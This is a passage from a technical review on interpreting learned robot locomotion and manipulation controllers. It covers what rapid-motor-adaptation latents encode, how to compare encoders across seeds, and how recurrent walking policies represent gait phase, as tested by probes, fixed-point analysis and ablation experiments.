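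In simulated tests with somewhat wider parameter ranges, the complete controller succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true $z$. A policy trained with domain randomization alone reached 62.4%. These figures are averages over three random seeds, which Kumar and colleagues compared only on performance.

### Slips, loads and single components

To see how the latent responds to a slip, Kumar and colleagues wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily plastic sheet. The robot succeeded in 90% of runs, and they plotted one. In that run, the robot started to slip at about two seconds, and the first and fifth components of $\hat z$ shifted. The gait then returned to roughly its old rhythm, with slightly higher knee torque, but the two components stayed at their new values. In another run, the researchers threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back,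 and the second and seventh components jumped and also stayed changed.

The adaptation module receives only half a second of data, so the lasting shift on the oil needs an explanation. The oily ground may affect the data in every half second of walking. The estimate may also partly sustain itself, since $\hat z$ changes the robot's actions, which become part of the module's next input. An experimenter could test this by briefly giving the policy the dry-floor $\hat z$ while the robot is still on the oil. If the module's own output then drifted back to its dry-floor value, the estimate would have been sustaining itself.

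The plots are not enough to conclude that component 1 encodes friction and component 2 encodes load, because each shows only two of the eight components and neither experiment varied friction or load over a range. The numbering is also arbitrary, because the policy's first layer takes weighted sums of $z$ and can exactly undo any invertible matrix applied to it. A single change in the environment moves $z$ along one vector, which may change one component or all eight, depending on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

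Quadcopter controllers differ in how their latents respond to a payload. In *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022), every component of the latent changed whenever the experimenters added a payload. In *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), several components reacted sharply to an off-center payload, but only some stayed shifted. The paper suggests that these components capture properties such as the distribution of mass. The two controllers might encode the same information about the payload in different coordinates.

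In *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) went further in interpreting single components. Their controller rotates objects with the fingertips of a four-fingered robot hand, and its encoder compresses nine object properties into eight numbers. In one continuous run on the real hand, they used six objects, switching every 30 s. One component rose with the object's diameter, and another was higher for lighter objects. In a two-dimensional map of the latent vectors, objects of different sizes and weights fell mostly in separate regions.

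This is better evidence than a single slip, because size and mass each took several values. But with only six objects, and eight components to choose from, a fairly strong match can arise by chance. If the components were independent of one another and of mass, at least one would correlate with mass beyond ±0.81 about a third of the time, under the usual normal approximation. The separate regions in the map are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on picking a component. Qi and colleagues trained five seeds but, like Kumar and colleagues, compared them only on performance, so it is unknown whether another seed would also have had a "diameter component".

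### Why the latent need not name physical parameters

Kumar and colleagues didn't intend $z$ to list physical quantities, and they write that it need not be correct in any "ground truth" sense as long as it leads to the right action. Their results support this, since the version that estimated $z$ succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 56.5% for a version that estimated the 17 parameters directly.

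An idealized robot shows how $z$ can serve the policy well and still leave mass undetermined. Suppose the robot's vertical acceleration is

$$\ddot y = \frac{s\,F(u)}{m} - g,$$

where $m$ is its mass, $s$ its motor strength and $F(u)$ the force that command $u$ would produce at normal strength. A 12 kg robot with strength 1.0 has $s/m = 1/12$. So does a 10.8 kg robot with strength 0.9. Every command moves the two robots identically, so their sensors record the same history. If the reward depends only on motion, the best action is also the same, and the encoder can give both robots the same $z$ at no cost.

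If $z$ varies linearly with the strength-to-mass ratio, a linear probe for the ratio scores an $R^2$ of 1. A probe for mass has to return one value for both robots, so it is wrong by at least 0.6 kg on one of them. Its average score can still look good. Take the ranges of Kumar and colleagues, with masses spread evenly from 12 to 18 kg and one common motor strength spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1. In logarithms the ratio is $\log s - \log m$, and the variances of the two terms are about 0.0034 and 0.0136. A probe for log mass therefore scores

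$$R^2 = \frac{0.0136}{0.0136 + 0.0034} = 0.80,$$

even though $z$ contains nothing but the ratio. A probe for log motor strength scores 0.20. The real A1 has twelve motor strengths. If they varied independently and only their average mattered, the mass probe would score 0.98. Mass would then look almost perfectly encoded simply because little else varied.

A better test uses environments in which mass and strength increase together, so that their ratio stays constant. If $z$ encodes only the ratio, the mass probe's prediction does not change as the true mass increases.

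The encoder could also keep mass and strength apart, because it receives them as separate inputs and its training doesn't penalize an unused distinction. Training might even encourage the distinction if the critic also receives $z$ and the distinction helps predict reward. The adaptation module, however, receives the same history from both idealized robots, so it has to return the same estimate for both. If the encoder does separate mass from strength, a probe would therefore find mass in $z$ but not in $\hat z$, so researchers should probe the two separately.

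This gap matters in practice. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, compressed 147 parameters into eight numbers and found that the module's error stayed too high, probably because the history did not determine $z$ fully. They retrained the policy to work with the imperfect estimates. *RAIWAY* (2026), on a two-legged robot with large wheels, changes the encoder's side of the problem as well. Its latent $l$ summarizes contact information, and the loss is

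$$\lambda\,\lVert l - \mathrm{sg}[\tilde l\,]\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[l] - \tilde l\,\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde l$ is the estimate from history and $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks the gradient, so each term trains only one of the two networks. The second term is the usual one. The first, whose weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, pulls the encoder toward latents that the history can predict. Applied to the two idealized robots, it would push their latents together.

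### What separates the two robots in practice

On a real robot, the effects of mass and motor strength do not cancel. A load on the trunk does not change the mass of the legs. For the same command, a motor at strength 0.9 accelerates a swinging leg about 10% less, so the joint history can reveal motor strength regardless of the load. Joint friction also does not decrease with motor strength. External pushes reveal the mass, since a 60 N force accelerates a 12 kg robot at 5.0 m/s² and a 10.8 kg robot at 5.6 m/s². On soft ground, the heavier robot sinks deeper.

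The two robots can earn different rewards even if they move identically. Kumar and colleagues penalize squared changes in ground force and in joint torque, in absolute units. If the lighter robot makes the same movements, its forces and torques are 0.9 times as large, so these penalties are 0.81 times as large. The reward for moving forward is unchanged, so the best compromise between speed and smoothness can differ. A policy that receives the true $z$ can then earn more reward by distinguishing the robots, but the adaptation module can only pass on the distinction if the robots' histories differ.

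Some designers give the policy explicit estimates of certain physical variables instead of relying on the latent to encode them. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), the policy receives an estimate of how the trunk's inertial properties differ from their standard values, along with separate latents for dynamics and terrain. Two controllers built this way would share the trunk estimate by design, but their latents could still differ.

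### Decoding a latent into many possible robots

If several combinations of parameters lead to the same behavior, a decoder that returns one value per parameter can't represent the range of values consistent with the latent. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, therefore trained a decoder that returns a probability distribution. They studied a quadrotor rather than a walking robot. Its policy uses an eight-number latent to set the four motor speeds, and the decoder predicts 19 parameters from that latent, including mass, arm length, inertia, drag, thrust coefficient and the motors' reaction time.

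They trained the encoder, policy and adaptation module together, with the same two-way loss as *RAIWAY*. They also trained the encoder's latent so that another network could reconstruct the physical parameters from it. This makes the latent easier to decode than a plain extrinsics vector, so a method that decodes it may not work on Kumar and colleagues' controller.

To train the decoder, they sampled 20,000 parameter vectors and recorded the latent $\hat z$ that the adaptation module produced for each. Flow matching then learns to turn random noise into plausible parameters. The procedure draws a noise vector $\theta_0$, takes a true parameter vector $\theta_1$ and picks a point between them,

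$$\theta_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\theta_0 + \tau\,\theta_1,$$

with a little extra noise. A network $v$ receives $\theta_\tau$, $\tau$ and the latent, and learns to predict the direction of travel by minimizing

$$\lVert v(\theta_\tau, \tau, \hat z) - (\theta_1 - \theta_0) \rVert^2.$$

To decode a latent, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in 50 small steps, which gives one possible robot. Starting from different noise gives a different robot that fits the same latent.

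Zhang and colleagues compared this decoder with a regression network that predicts a single parameter vector. They replayed recorded flights of the real quadrotor, put the decoded parameters into a standard flight controller, and measured how closely its motor commands matched the learned policy's. In the fastest maneuver, a five-second figure-eight, flow matching gave an error of 0.032, where 1 is full motor speed, and a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's commands. Regression gave an error of 0.059 and a correlation of 0.08. When they attached a 100 g off-center payload in flight, the error was 0.031 and the correlation 0.81 with flow matching, compared with 0.064 and 0.61 with regression.

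Their explanation is that regression averages over robots that fit the latent equally well, and the average may not fit it. Averaging does no harm for the ratio of motor strength to mass, because all pairs with the same ratio lie on a straight line, so their average has that ratio too. It fails when the equivalent robots lie on a curve. For example, a quadrotor's maximum thrust is proportional to its thrust coefficient times the square of its top motor speed. In arbitrary units, a coefficient of 4 with speed 1 and a coefficient of 1 with speed 2 both give 4. Their average, a coefficient of 2.5 with speed 1.5, gives 5.6, so a controller that uses the averaged values sets the motors about 16% too slow to hover.

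This is a good reason to predict a distribution, but the experiment doesn't show that averaging caused the whole gap. The regression's commands oscillated around the policy's, which could also happen if the network had overfitted its 20,000 examples. The experiment also compared motor commands rather than parameters, although Zhang and colleagues had measured the quadrotor's mass, dimensions and motor constants. The flight controller in the replay doesn't use drag, motor reaction time or external torque, so the replay cannot check 7 of the 19 decoded parameters.

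Another experiment gives some evidence about motor reaction time. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues slowed the motors' response and used the decoded robots to retune a higher-level controller during flight. Average heading error fell from 14.3 degrees with fixed settings to 7.9. It fell only to 13.8 when the same tuning procedure used the quadrotor's standard parameters with random changes of up to 20%. The latent therefore seems to contain useful information about the slower motors. Average position error was 0.71 m with fixed settings, 0.55 m with the decoded robots and 0.58 m with the randomly changed parameters. The last two are too close to distinguish given how much the 100 flights varied.

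For walking robots, a decoder that outputs a distribution would suit friction well, because it could return the whole range of values consistent with a gait that doesn't slip. Zhang and colleagues caution that systems with contacts may need richer models.

### Parts of the latent that do not reach the action

A latent can contain a parameter that the policy doesn't use. In *Learning adaptive manipulation of objects with revolute joint*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that opens cabinet doors. Before training the policy, they trained an autoencoder to compress 16 parameters, such as the door's size, density and friction, into a latent $z$ of eight numbers. Because the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the parameters, $z$ may retain details that are useless for opening a door. They divide $z$ into a policy-aware part, which affects the policy's output, and a policy-unaware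 part, which does not.

They argue that the adaptation module can't estimate the unaware part accurately and that the resulting noise harms the policy. Taken literally, this can't be right, because errors in a part that never affects the output are harmless. The damage more likely comes from components with a weak effect, or from the module using capacity on irrelevant details. Their remedy makes sense in either case. They froze the policy and retrained the module to minimize the difference between the policy's actions under the estimated and true $z$. On real doors, the average force fell from 20.2 to 18.7 N and the peak force from 51.9 to 44.0 N. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) trains its module to match both a 12-number latent and the resulting actions.

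Yu, Guo and colleagues did not measure which directions of $z$ were policy-aware. The derivative of the action with respect to the latent offers a way to do it. At a given state, a small change $u$ in the latent leaves the action unchanged, to first order, if

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z}\,u = 0.$$

The door policy outputs two numbers, so this derivative is a 2 × 8 matrix, and at every state at least six independent directions of $z$ have no immediate effect on the output. These directions can differ between states, and a direction is unaware in the full sense only if it has no effect at any state. The A1's policy outputs twelve joint targets from eight latent numbers, so it may have no such direction.

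In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small humanoid's walking policy used its latent. Additional layers, with their own learning rate, use the latent to rescale and shift the activations in each layer of the policy. The researchers compared performance with the true latent to performance with a latent of all zeros, over seven seeds. At the lowest learning rate for the additional layers, the two were nearly identical, so the policy largely ignored the latent. At higher rates, performance with the zero latent fell toward zero. Because the encoder receives friction as an input, a probe might have found friction in the latent whether or not the policy used it.

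Performance may drop with zeros only because the policy never received an all-zero latent in training, so the drop does not show that the policy needs information about the particular environment. This explanation is plausible because when Hu and colleagues searched for one fixed latent that worked well across all their simulated environments, the policy earned an average return of 305 with it, compared with 316 when each environment had its own latent. A fairer test would be to give the policy the latent of another, randomly chosen environment. If performance barely changed, the policy would depend little on the differences between environments.

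Their experiments also show how a small error in $\hat z$ can be misleading. When they trained an adaptation module in the style of Kumar and colleagues for this policy, its prediction error fell during training, but the return was only 10. They suspect that the policy was very sensitive to small changes in the latent. Squared error weights all directions of $z$ equally, so it can be small even when $\hat z$ is wrong in the few directions that the policy may depend on strongly.

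### Comparing two encoders on the same parameters

Suppose an engineer trains two A1 controllers, A and B, from different seeds. A researcher can compare what they encode without making either robot walk, by drawing thousands of parameter vectors $e$, feeding each one to both encoders and collecting the pairs $\mu_A(e)$ and $\mu_B(e)$.

The next step is to fit a linear map from one set of latents to the other, but the resulting score needs a baseline. Suppose the 17 parameters are uncorrelated and scaled to equal variance, and both encoders are random linear maps. Each encoder then keeps 8 of 17 dimensions, and A's latent predicts on average $8/17 = 0.47$ of the variance in B's. Even untrained encoders would therefore look moderately similar. A high overall score could also come mostly from the motor strengths, which make up 12 of the 17 inputs, and would then be weak evidence that both encoders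 represent friction.

Varying friction alone doesn't solve the problem. As friction rises, each controller's latent vector traces a curve through its eight-dimensional space, and if neither curve crosses itself, some nonlinear map always carries one onto the other. The comparison has to include the policy, because the policy determines how movement along the curve changes the action.

By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in the parameters on the action is

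$$C(x,e) = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial e}.$$

For the A1, this is a 12 × 8 matrix times an 8 × 17 matrix, so $C$ is 12 × 17. Now relabel the latent with any smooth, invertible function, $z' = \psi(z)$, and adjust the policy so that its actions stay the same. If $D$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\psi$, the two factors become

$$\frac{\partial \pi'}{\partial z'} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z}\,D^{-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mu'}{\partial e} = D\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial e}.$$

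$D^{-1}D$ cancels in the product, so $C$ is unchanged. $C$ stays meaningful even if the two controllers have latents of different lengths, because its rows correspond to joints and its columns to physical parameters.

The friction column of $C$ gives the change in each joint target per unit of friction. If the column for three joints at one moment of the stride is (0.04, −0.02, 0.06) radians for controller A and (0.02, −0.01, 0.03) for controller B, the cosine between them is 1, and B makes the same adjustment at half the size. A third controller with (0.03, 0.06, 0) has a cosine of 0 with A, so it responds to friction in an unrelated way, even though friction may be perfectly decodable from all three latents.

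The same matrix can test whether a controller encodes mass or the strength-to-mass ratio. Going from the 10.8 kg robot to the 12 kg one adds 1.2 kg and raises every motor strength by 0.1. If the policy depends only on the ratio, multiplying $C$ by this combined change gives approximately zero, even though the mass and strength columns are nonzero.

Some precautions apply in practice:

- The derivative may be close to zero at high friction, where feet rarely slip, and the direction of a tiny vector is mostly noise. Comparing the actions at two friction values, such as 0.2 and 1.0, avoids this and is just as independent of how $z$ is labelled.
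- Two unrelated directions in twelve dimensions have cosines that typically fall within about ±0.3 of zero, so the researcher needs many states. A useful control is the cosine between A's friction column and B's mass column, because two policies might make the same correction to any disturbance.
- Both policies must receive the same state $x$, but a state from A's gait may be unfamiliar to B. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that robot-arm policies trained from different seeds can solve the same task in substantially different ways. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison on states from each controller's own walking.

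The result would describe the controller in simulation, where it receives the true $z$. On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder, so friction affects the action only as far as it shows in the recent history. The matrix $C$ describes only the immediate response, not how small adjustments add up over several strides, and it does not show whether the latents have similar geometry. But it does address the causal claim directly, because replacing $\mu(e)$ with the latent for the same environment at another friction value is an interchange intervention, and the researcher can make the same swap in both controllers.

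No one appears to have compared the encoders of independently trained rapid-motor-adaptation controllers, although Kumar and colleagues trained three seeds and Qi and colleagues five, which would have been enough for a first attempt. The closest work concerns vision. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) fitted affine maps between image encoders from separately trained agents and found that, after mapping, matching frames had nearly identical latents. *Perception Stitching* (2024) reports a similar relationship between the image encoders of robot policies, and cites earlier findings that approximately distance-preserving maps relate latents from different seeds and from robots with different kinematics. These results make agreement between two extrinsics encoders plausible. But an image encoder has to represent a scene in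 which much is visible, while an extrinsics encoder can drop any parameter the policy doesn't need, and two seeds may drop different ones.

Only part of the method applies to robots with different bodies. Friction means the same for the A1 and for Cassie, the biped in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, so a researcher can vary it for both while holding each robot's other parameters at their standard values. But the friction column has twelve entries for the A1 and ten for Cassie, and the joints do not correspond. The comparison would have to use a quantity that can be measured on both robots, such as how much step length or sideways foot force changes when the latent shifts from high friction to low.

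## Gait phase and speed in recurrent controllers, observed and perturbed

An extrinsics vector describes conditions that last for many strides, such as friction and load, whereas contact phase changes at every time step. A recurrent controller could track phase by computing it from the current joint angles each time, or by storing it in its recurrent state and advancing it at each time step. A probe can't distinguish these, because it could decode phase in both cases.

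*Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024) gives a general form for a stored phase. For a single oscillator it is

$$\dot\varphi = \omega + f(\varphi, x),$$

where $\omega$ is a fixed rate and $x$ is the robot's state. If $f = 0$, the phase is a clock that runs on regardless of what the legs do. Otherwise, feedback from the body speeds it up or slows it down. That paper builds its oscillators into the controller. A network trained only on reward may develop something equivalent, or it may store no phase at all.

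### Activity as a trajectory

Most of the evidence on walking comes from one research group, which trained policies for a simulated ANYmal, a quadruped with 12 joints. The network has two feedforward layers, an LSTM with 128 units and an output layer that sets the joint torques. Each LSTM unit carries two numbers between time steps: a cell state, which serves as longer-term memory, and a hidden state, which is also the unit's output. The recurrent state is therefore 256 numbers, updated every 20 ms. The policy receives joint angles, joint speeds, the velocity command and the body's true velocity, but no gait clock.

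To see how these numbers change together, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activity varies most. They then plot the activity along the top two or three. One stride gives 20 to 50 points, which form a closed loop in steady walking. Each position on the loop corresponds to a point in the stride.

Another tool is the search for fixed points. A researcher holds the input constant at $\bar x$ and looks for recurrent states that the update leaves unchanged:

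$$F(h^*, \bar x) = h^*.$$

If all eigenvalues of the update's derivative at $h^*$ have magnitude below 1, nearby activity settles at $h^*$, which is then an attractor. If some have magnitude above 1 and others below, nearby activity approaches $h^*$ along some directions and moves away along others, and $h^*$ is a saddle.

### Cycles in the motion and loops in the network

A robot's motion passes through recurring phases regardless of what its controller computes internally. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, recorded 5,000 states from a trained policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane. They projected the states onto two dimensions, grouped them into clusters and chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster most predictable. Of the ten resulting clusters, nine each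 led to one successor more than 70% of the time. The tenth, in which the robot rises into the air, led about equally often to two successors, one starting a short cycle and the other a longer one.

In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026), the same group added the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D, and clustered tuples of state, action, next state and next action. Both studies clustered the robot's motion rather than the controller's hidden activations, so a hand-written controller that moved the robot in the same way would produce the same clusters.

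The second study also scores how regularly the phases follow one another. If $w_i$ is the share of time steps in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of going from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ in one step, the score is

$$C = \sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\ne i} P_{ij}.$$

The score averaged 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.46 for Ant and 0.02 for Walker2D. Walker2D's phases could still follow one another regularly despite its low score. If every phase lasted $n$ steps and always led to the same successor, the score would be $1/n^2$, which is about 0.02 for seven-step phases.

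Periodic motion produces periodic sensor readings, and these alone can produce a loop in the activations. In a feedforward network the reason is trivial, since the same input always gives the same activations. For recurrent networks, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, prove a similar result under one condition. Suppose the input $u$ repeats every $T$ steps, and each update brings any two recurrent states in some region closer together, without moving them out of it:

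$$\lVert F(h,u) - F(h',u)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert h - h'\rVert, \qquad \lambda < 1.$$

Over one period, the distance between the two states shrinks to at most $\lambda^T$ times its initial value. A map that shrinks all distances in this way has exactly one fixed point, so the region contains exactly one trajectory that repeats every $T$ steps, and all others converge to it. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a stride of 25 steps, the distance falls to at most about 7% of its initial value in one stride.

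The proof doesn't require the network to be trained or to contain an oscillator. A unit that keeps 90% of its previous value and adds 10% of a hip angle meets the condition. Several such units, driven by different joints, would trace a loop from which a probe could read gait phase. The phase confound in probing therefore also arises in units with memory. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, accordingly call cyclic activity unsurprising in a walking controller.

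A measurement on the Unitree Go2 quadruped illustrates this. Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, analyzed 64 hidden units of a feedforward network that outputs joint targets directly. They used dynamic mode decomposition, which fits one matrix $A$ so that

$$h_{t+1} \approx A h_t.$$

Each complex eigenvalue of $A$ describes an oscillation, and its angle in the complex plane gives the frequency. The two leading oscillations had frequencies close to the rate at which the feet rise and fall and to twice that rate. Together they accounted for 78% to 89% of the fitted weight in one selected rollout at each of three speeds.

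The controller, however, keeps a running phase outside the network and gives the network the sine and cosine of that phase as inputs. The doubled frequency isn't surprising either, because a nonlinear unit that squares a sine wave produces one with half the period. The network's outputs can shift the phase forward or back, so the whole controller does store a phase, but engineers built it in. The result shows that periodic activity is prominent in one trained network, but not whether such a network would develop a phase variable without being given one.

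### Loops in policies for mazes and games

Li and colleagues looked for loops in a wide range of trained recurrent policies, none of which controlled a legged robot. The tasks were small mazes, in which the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and arcade-style games from the Procgen benchmark. The policies used plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units or Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. Some learned by proximal policy optimization and others by evolution strategies, which improve the weights by random variation and selection.

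Each agent repeated the same maze or level many times, and its recurrent state carried over when the environment reset after each attempt. Once the agent had settled on a route, its activity formed a closed loop in every reported combination of task, algorithm and architecture. After a disturbance, the activity usually returned to the loop quickly, but in two games with many moving opponents it could wander for much longer.

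They also started pairs of runs from nearly identical states and measured how fast the difference grew or shrank. It shrank in trained policies and grew in untrained ones. Training therefore seems to bring about the condition in the theorem, which does not hold automatically.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one successful attempt and replayed them in a cycle to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random recurrent states. Most runs settled into stable loops, but most of those loops produced the wrong actions, so finding a loop reveals little about behavior by itself. Li and colleagues call the loops with wrong actions "ghost orbits". The recorded input sustains them, but an agent acting on them would soon receive different input. Only a small part of the state space held loops that reproduced the recorded actions. Walking policies could be checked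 the same way, by replaying one stride of sensor readings and comparing the resulting joint commands with the original ones.

Loops for similar routes had centers close together in the network's state space. The distances between centers correlated with the distances between routes at 0.75 to 0.95 in three configurations. When the researchers kept only the dimensions most closely related to the route and randomized the rest, a maze agent could skip its exploration and follow the best route at once. This is evidence that the agent not only carries decodable information about the route but also uses it.

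On the same game level, the loops of different architectures had similar shapes when plotted. This compares separately trained networks, but only visually, and the similarity could come from the shared level, which gives every successful agent a similar sequence of observations. Li and colleagues leave non-episodic continuous control, which includes steady walking, to future work.

### Tangling and speed axes in a walking network

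If a loop can simply follow the input, researchers need a measure of how far the network's own state could be driving it. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, borrowed one from research on monkeys, called trajectory tangling:

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot x_t - \dot x_{t'}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - x_{t'}\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity at time $t$, $\dot x_t$ is its rate of change, and $\varepsilon$, set to one tenth of the variance, keeps the denominator away from zero. $Q$ is large when the activity passes through nearly the same state twice but moves off in different directions. A network can do this only if its input differs between the two passes, because otherwise its state alone determines what comes next.

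The circle $(\cos t, \sin t)$ and the figure of eight $(\sin t, \sin 2t)$ both have a total variance of 1, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On the circle, $Q$ is 0.98 everywhere. The figure of eight passes through its center twice per cycle, with velocities $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The squared difference between these velocities is 4 and the distance between the two positions is 0, so $Q = 4/0.1 = 40$.

Rush and colleagues found a similar contrast in ANYmal's controller. At 2 m/s, the LSTM's cell states followed a smooth, nearly circular path, while the 12 torque commands followed a figure of eight and were more tangled. The cell states were also less tangled than the torques when the researchers compared opposite motions, such as walking forward and backward.

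Low tangling means that the recurrent state could generate the rhythm, but not that it does. The leaky units in the earlier example smooth their input, so they would tend to have low tangling too. Two observations suggest that the input has considerable influence. First, a policy that also received its own previous torques had more tangled activity. Second, forward and backward walking produced loops that ran in opposite directions, unlike those in the motor cortex of monkeys that pedaled forward and backward. If the activity follows the joints, its loops should reverse, because the joints' movements roughly reverse when the robot walks backward.

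In the same study, the researchers looked for a direction in the activity that represents speed. They commanded seven forward speeds from 0.8 to 2.0 m/s and averaged the activity over the stride at each one. They searched within principal components 3 to 12 for the direction along which the seven averages differed most. Plotted against this speed axis, the loops formed a stack of ellipses, one for each speed. The researchers found similar arrangements for sideways and turning speeds.

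Rush and colleagues expected the loops to separate. The robot takes about 1.8 strides per second at the lowest speed and 2.3 at the highest, and a recurrent network generally has to move to a different region of its state space to run through a cycle faster. A simpler explanation is that the policy receives both the commanded and the true speed, and a constant change in an input shifts the average activity of most units. The search also had ten coefficients with which to separate only seven averages. Feeding the same recordings to an untrained network would show how much of the separation comes from the inputs.

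The directions of neural activity that carry gait phase may also change when the robot walks backward or turns the other way. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* measures subspace overlap, which is 1 when the main directions of activity in one condition capture the activity in another condition as well as that condition's own main directions do. Reversing the turning command gave an average overlap of 0.40, and reversing the forward command gave 0.24. A phase probe fitted on forward walking might therefore fail on backward walking, even in the same network.

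In the 2023 study, Rush and colleagues also compared separately trained agents. They report that individual units behaved differently from one agent to the next, but the structure of the activity was nearly identical. This is one of the few observations of walking networks across seeds. How much the similarity means depends on what produces it, because networks that receive the same periodic inputs may form similar loops even if they use those loops differently.

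### Pushing the activity along and across its path

In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) changed the networks' activity directly. They trained two LSTM policies for ANYmal, letting the training gradient pass back through at most 16 time steps (320 ms, or about three quarters of a stride at 2 m/s) in one and 4 steps (80 ms) in the other. After training with random pushes on the body, the 16-step policy reliably withstood sideways forces of about three times the robot's weight. The 4-step policy was less robust than a feedforward policy trained for comparison.

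They then set the sensory input to zero and searched for fixed points. The 16-step network had three: two attractors and a saddle between them. The 4-step network had seven: two attractors, four saddles and one point on the border of stability. When told to stand, the 16-step robot balanced almost motionless, while the 4-step robot stepped in place.

The 16-step network's activity spiraled into one of its attractors, so it had no self-sustaining rhythm in that condition. It might still have one during walking, because the velocity command was also zero and a command to walk might start a rhythm. It is also unclear whether the shorter gradient caused the extra fixed points, because there was only one network of each kind and another seed might have given a different count.

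In the perturbation experiment, the 16-step robot walked at 2 m/s while the researchers briefly pushed its recurrent state along the first principal component. A push when the activity was already moving in that direction shifted the rhythm, and the shift was visible in all four leading components. The same push later in the stride, when the activity was moving at right angles to it, left the gait virtually unaffected. A push along the fourth component also had little effect.

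The geometry of a circle explains the difference. Let the activity be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and push it by a small amount $\epsilon$ along the first axis. To first order, the phase and the radius $r$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\sin\theta, \qquad \Delta r = \epsilon\cos\theta.$$

At $\theta = 90°$ the activity is moving along the first axis, so a push of 0.2 along that axis changes the phase by 0.2 radians, or 3% of a stride. At $\theta = 0$ the same push changes only the radius. The stable loop returns the radius to normal, but nothing on flat ground corrects the phase, so the change in timing lasts.

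This is better evidence than a probe score that the network uses this variable, because the rhythm changed when the researchers changed the activity. As a control, they applied a push of equal size at a different moment. They measured the rhythm in the network's activity, but the robot kept walking, so the timing of its feet presumably shifted too.

However, a lasting shift doesn't prove that the network stores the phase. The push may have delayed the legs by altering the torques for a few steps, and a network that merely followed the joints would then also stay late. The push also wasn't a full interchange intervention, which would require copying in the recurrent state from a quarter of a stride later and checking whether the feet land early by the predicted amount.

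*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* describes only three such trials, one for each kind of push, with the same pattern of results. The evidence for the directional effect therefore comes from a few pushes to one or two networks, all for the same simulated robot.

### Walking with the recurrent state held still

In the 2024 article, the researchers also removed the rhythm from the recurrent state by holding units at their average values over a normal stride. This places the activity near the center of the loop, where it carries no information about phase. With all 256 recurrent numbers held this way, the robot still walked, at 1.6 m/s instead of 2.0. Information about the stride's phase could reach the torques only through the current sensor readings. On flat ground, then, this controller doesn't need a stored phase to walk, although it walks faster when the recurrent state is free to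 change.

When Rush and colleagues set the recurrent state to zero in 2023, fragile controllers kept walking, which they took as a sign that these controllers had weaker recurrence than robust ones. But in the 2024 experiment, the most robust of four policies also walked with its recurrent state fixed at its average. The two interventions are not equivalent, though, because zero may be further than the average from the values many units usually take.

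Recovering from a shove depended much more on the recurrent state. With no ablation, the robot always recovered from a sideways force of 3.5 times its weight that lasted 80 ms and began as one diagonal pair of feet landed. Rush and colleagues ablated random sets of units during such shoves and compared how often each unit had been ablated when the robot fell. This identified seven of the 128 cell states, and holding only those at their averages cut the recovery rate to 3%.

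The seven units might encode phase, sideways motion or something else that matters in a fall, but the experiment doesn't show which. Phase is a reasonable candidate because recovery depends heavily on timing. In tests over the whole stride, the recovery rate was 98% for a shove at the start and 5% for one 200 ms later. But the ablation began before the shove, so it may also have changed the gait beforehand. A controller trained from a second seed would also have its important units in different places.

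*Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), Rush's dissertation, reports that the recovery movement, a quick outward swing of the legs at the hip, appears on various robot bodies. This shared behavior doesn't show that the networks produce it by the same internal means.

Ablating inputs is more informative about speed than the speed axis is. When the researchers fixed the forward-velocity reading at zero, the robot accelerated until it fell. The controller evidently compares measured speed with commanded speed and has no internal estimate good enough to replace the reading. A blind policy, which never receives that reading, would have to work differently, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on one.

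### Stored phase, sensed phase or both

A different quadruped gives the opposite result on rhythm. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes an LSTM policy trained on an ordinary walking reward, with no built-in oscillator, for a robot with unreliable sensors. On the real robot, the hidden state kept up a trot-like rhythm without sensor confirmation, and the policy used inertial sensor readings to adjust the movement for balance. The paper compares this to animals whose spinal circuits maintain a gait after surgeons cut the sensory nerves. In a feedforward policy, by contrast, delayed sensor readings distorted the hidden activity pattern.

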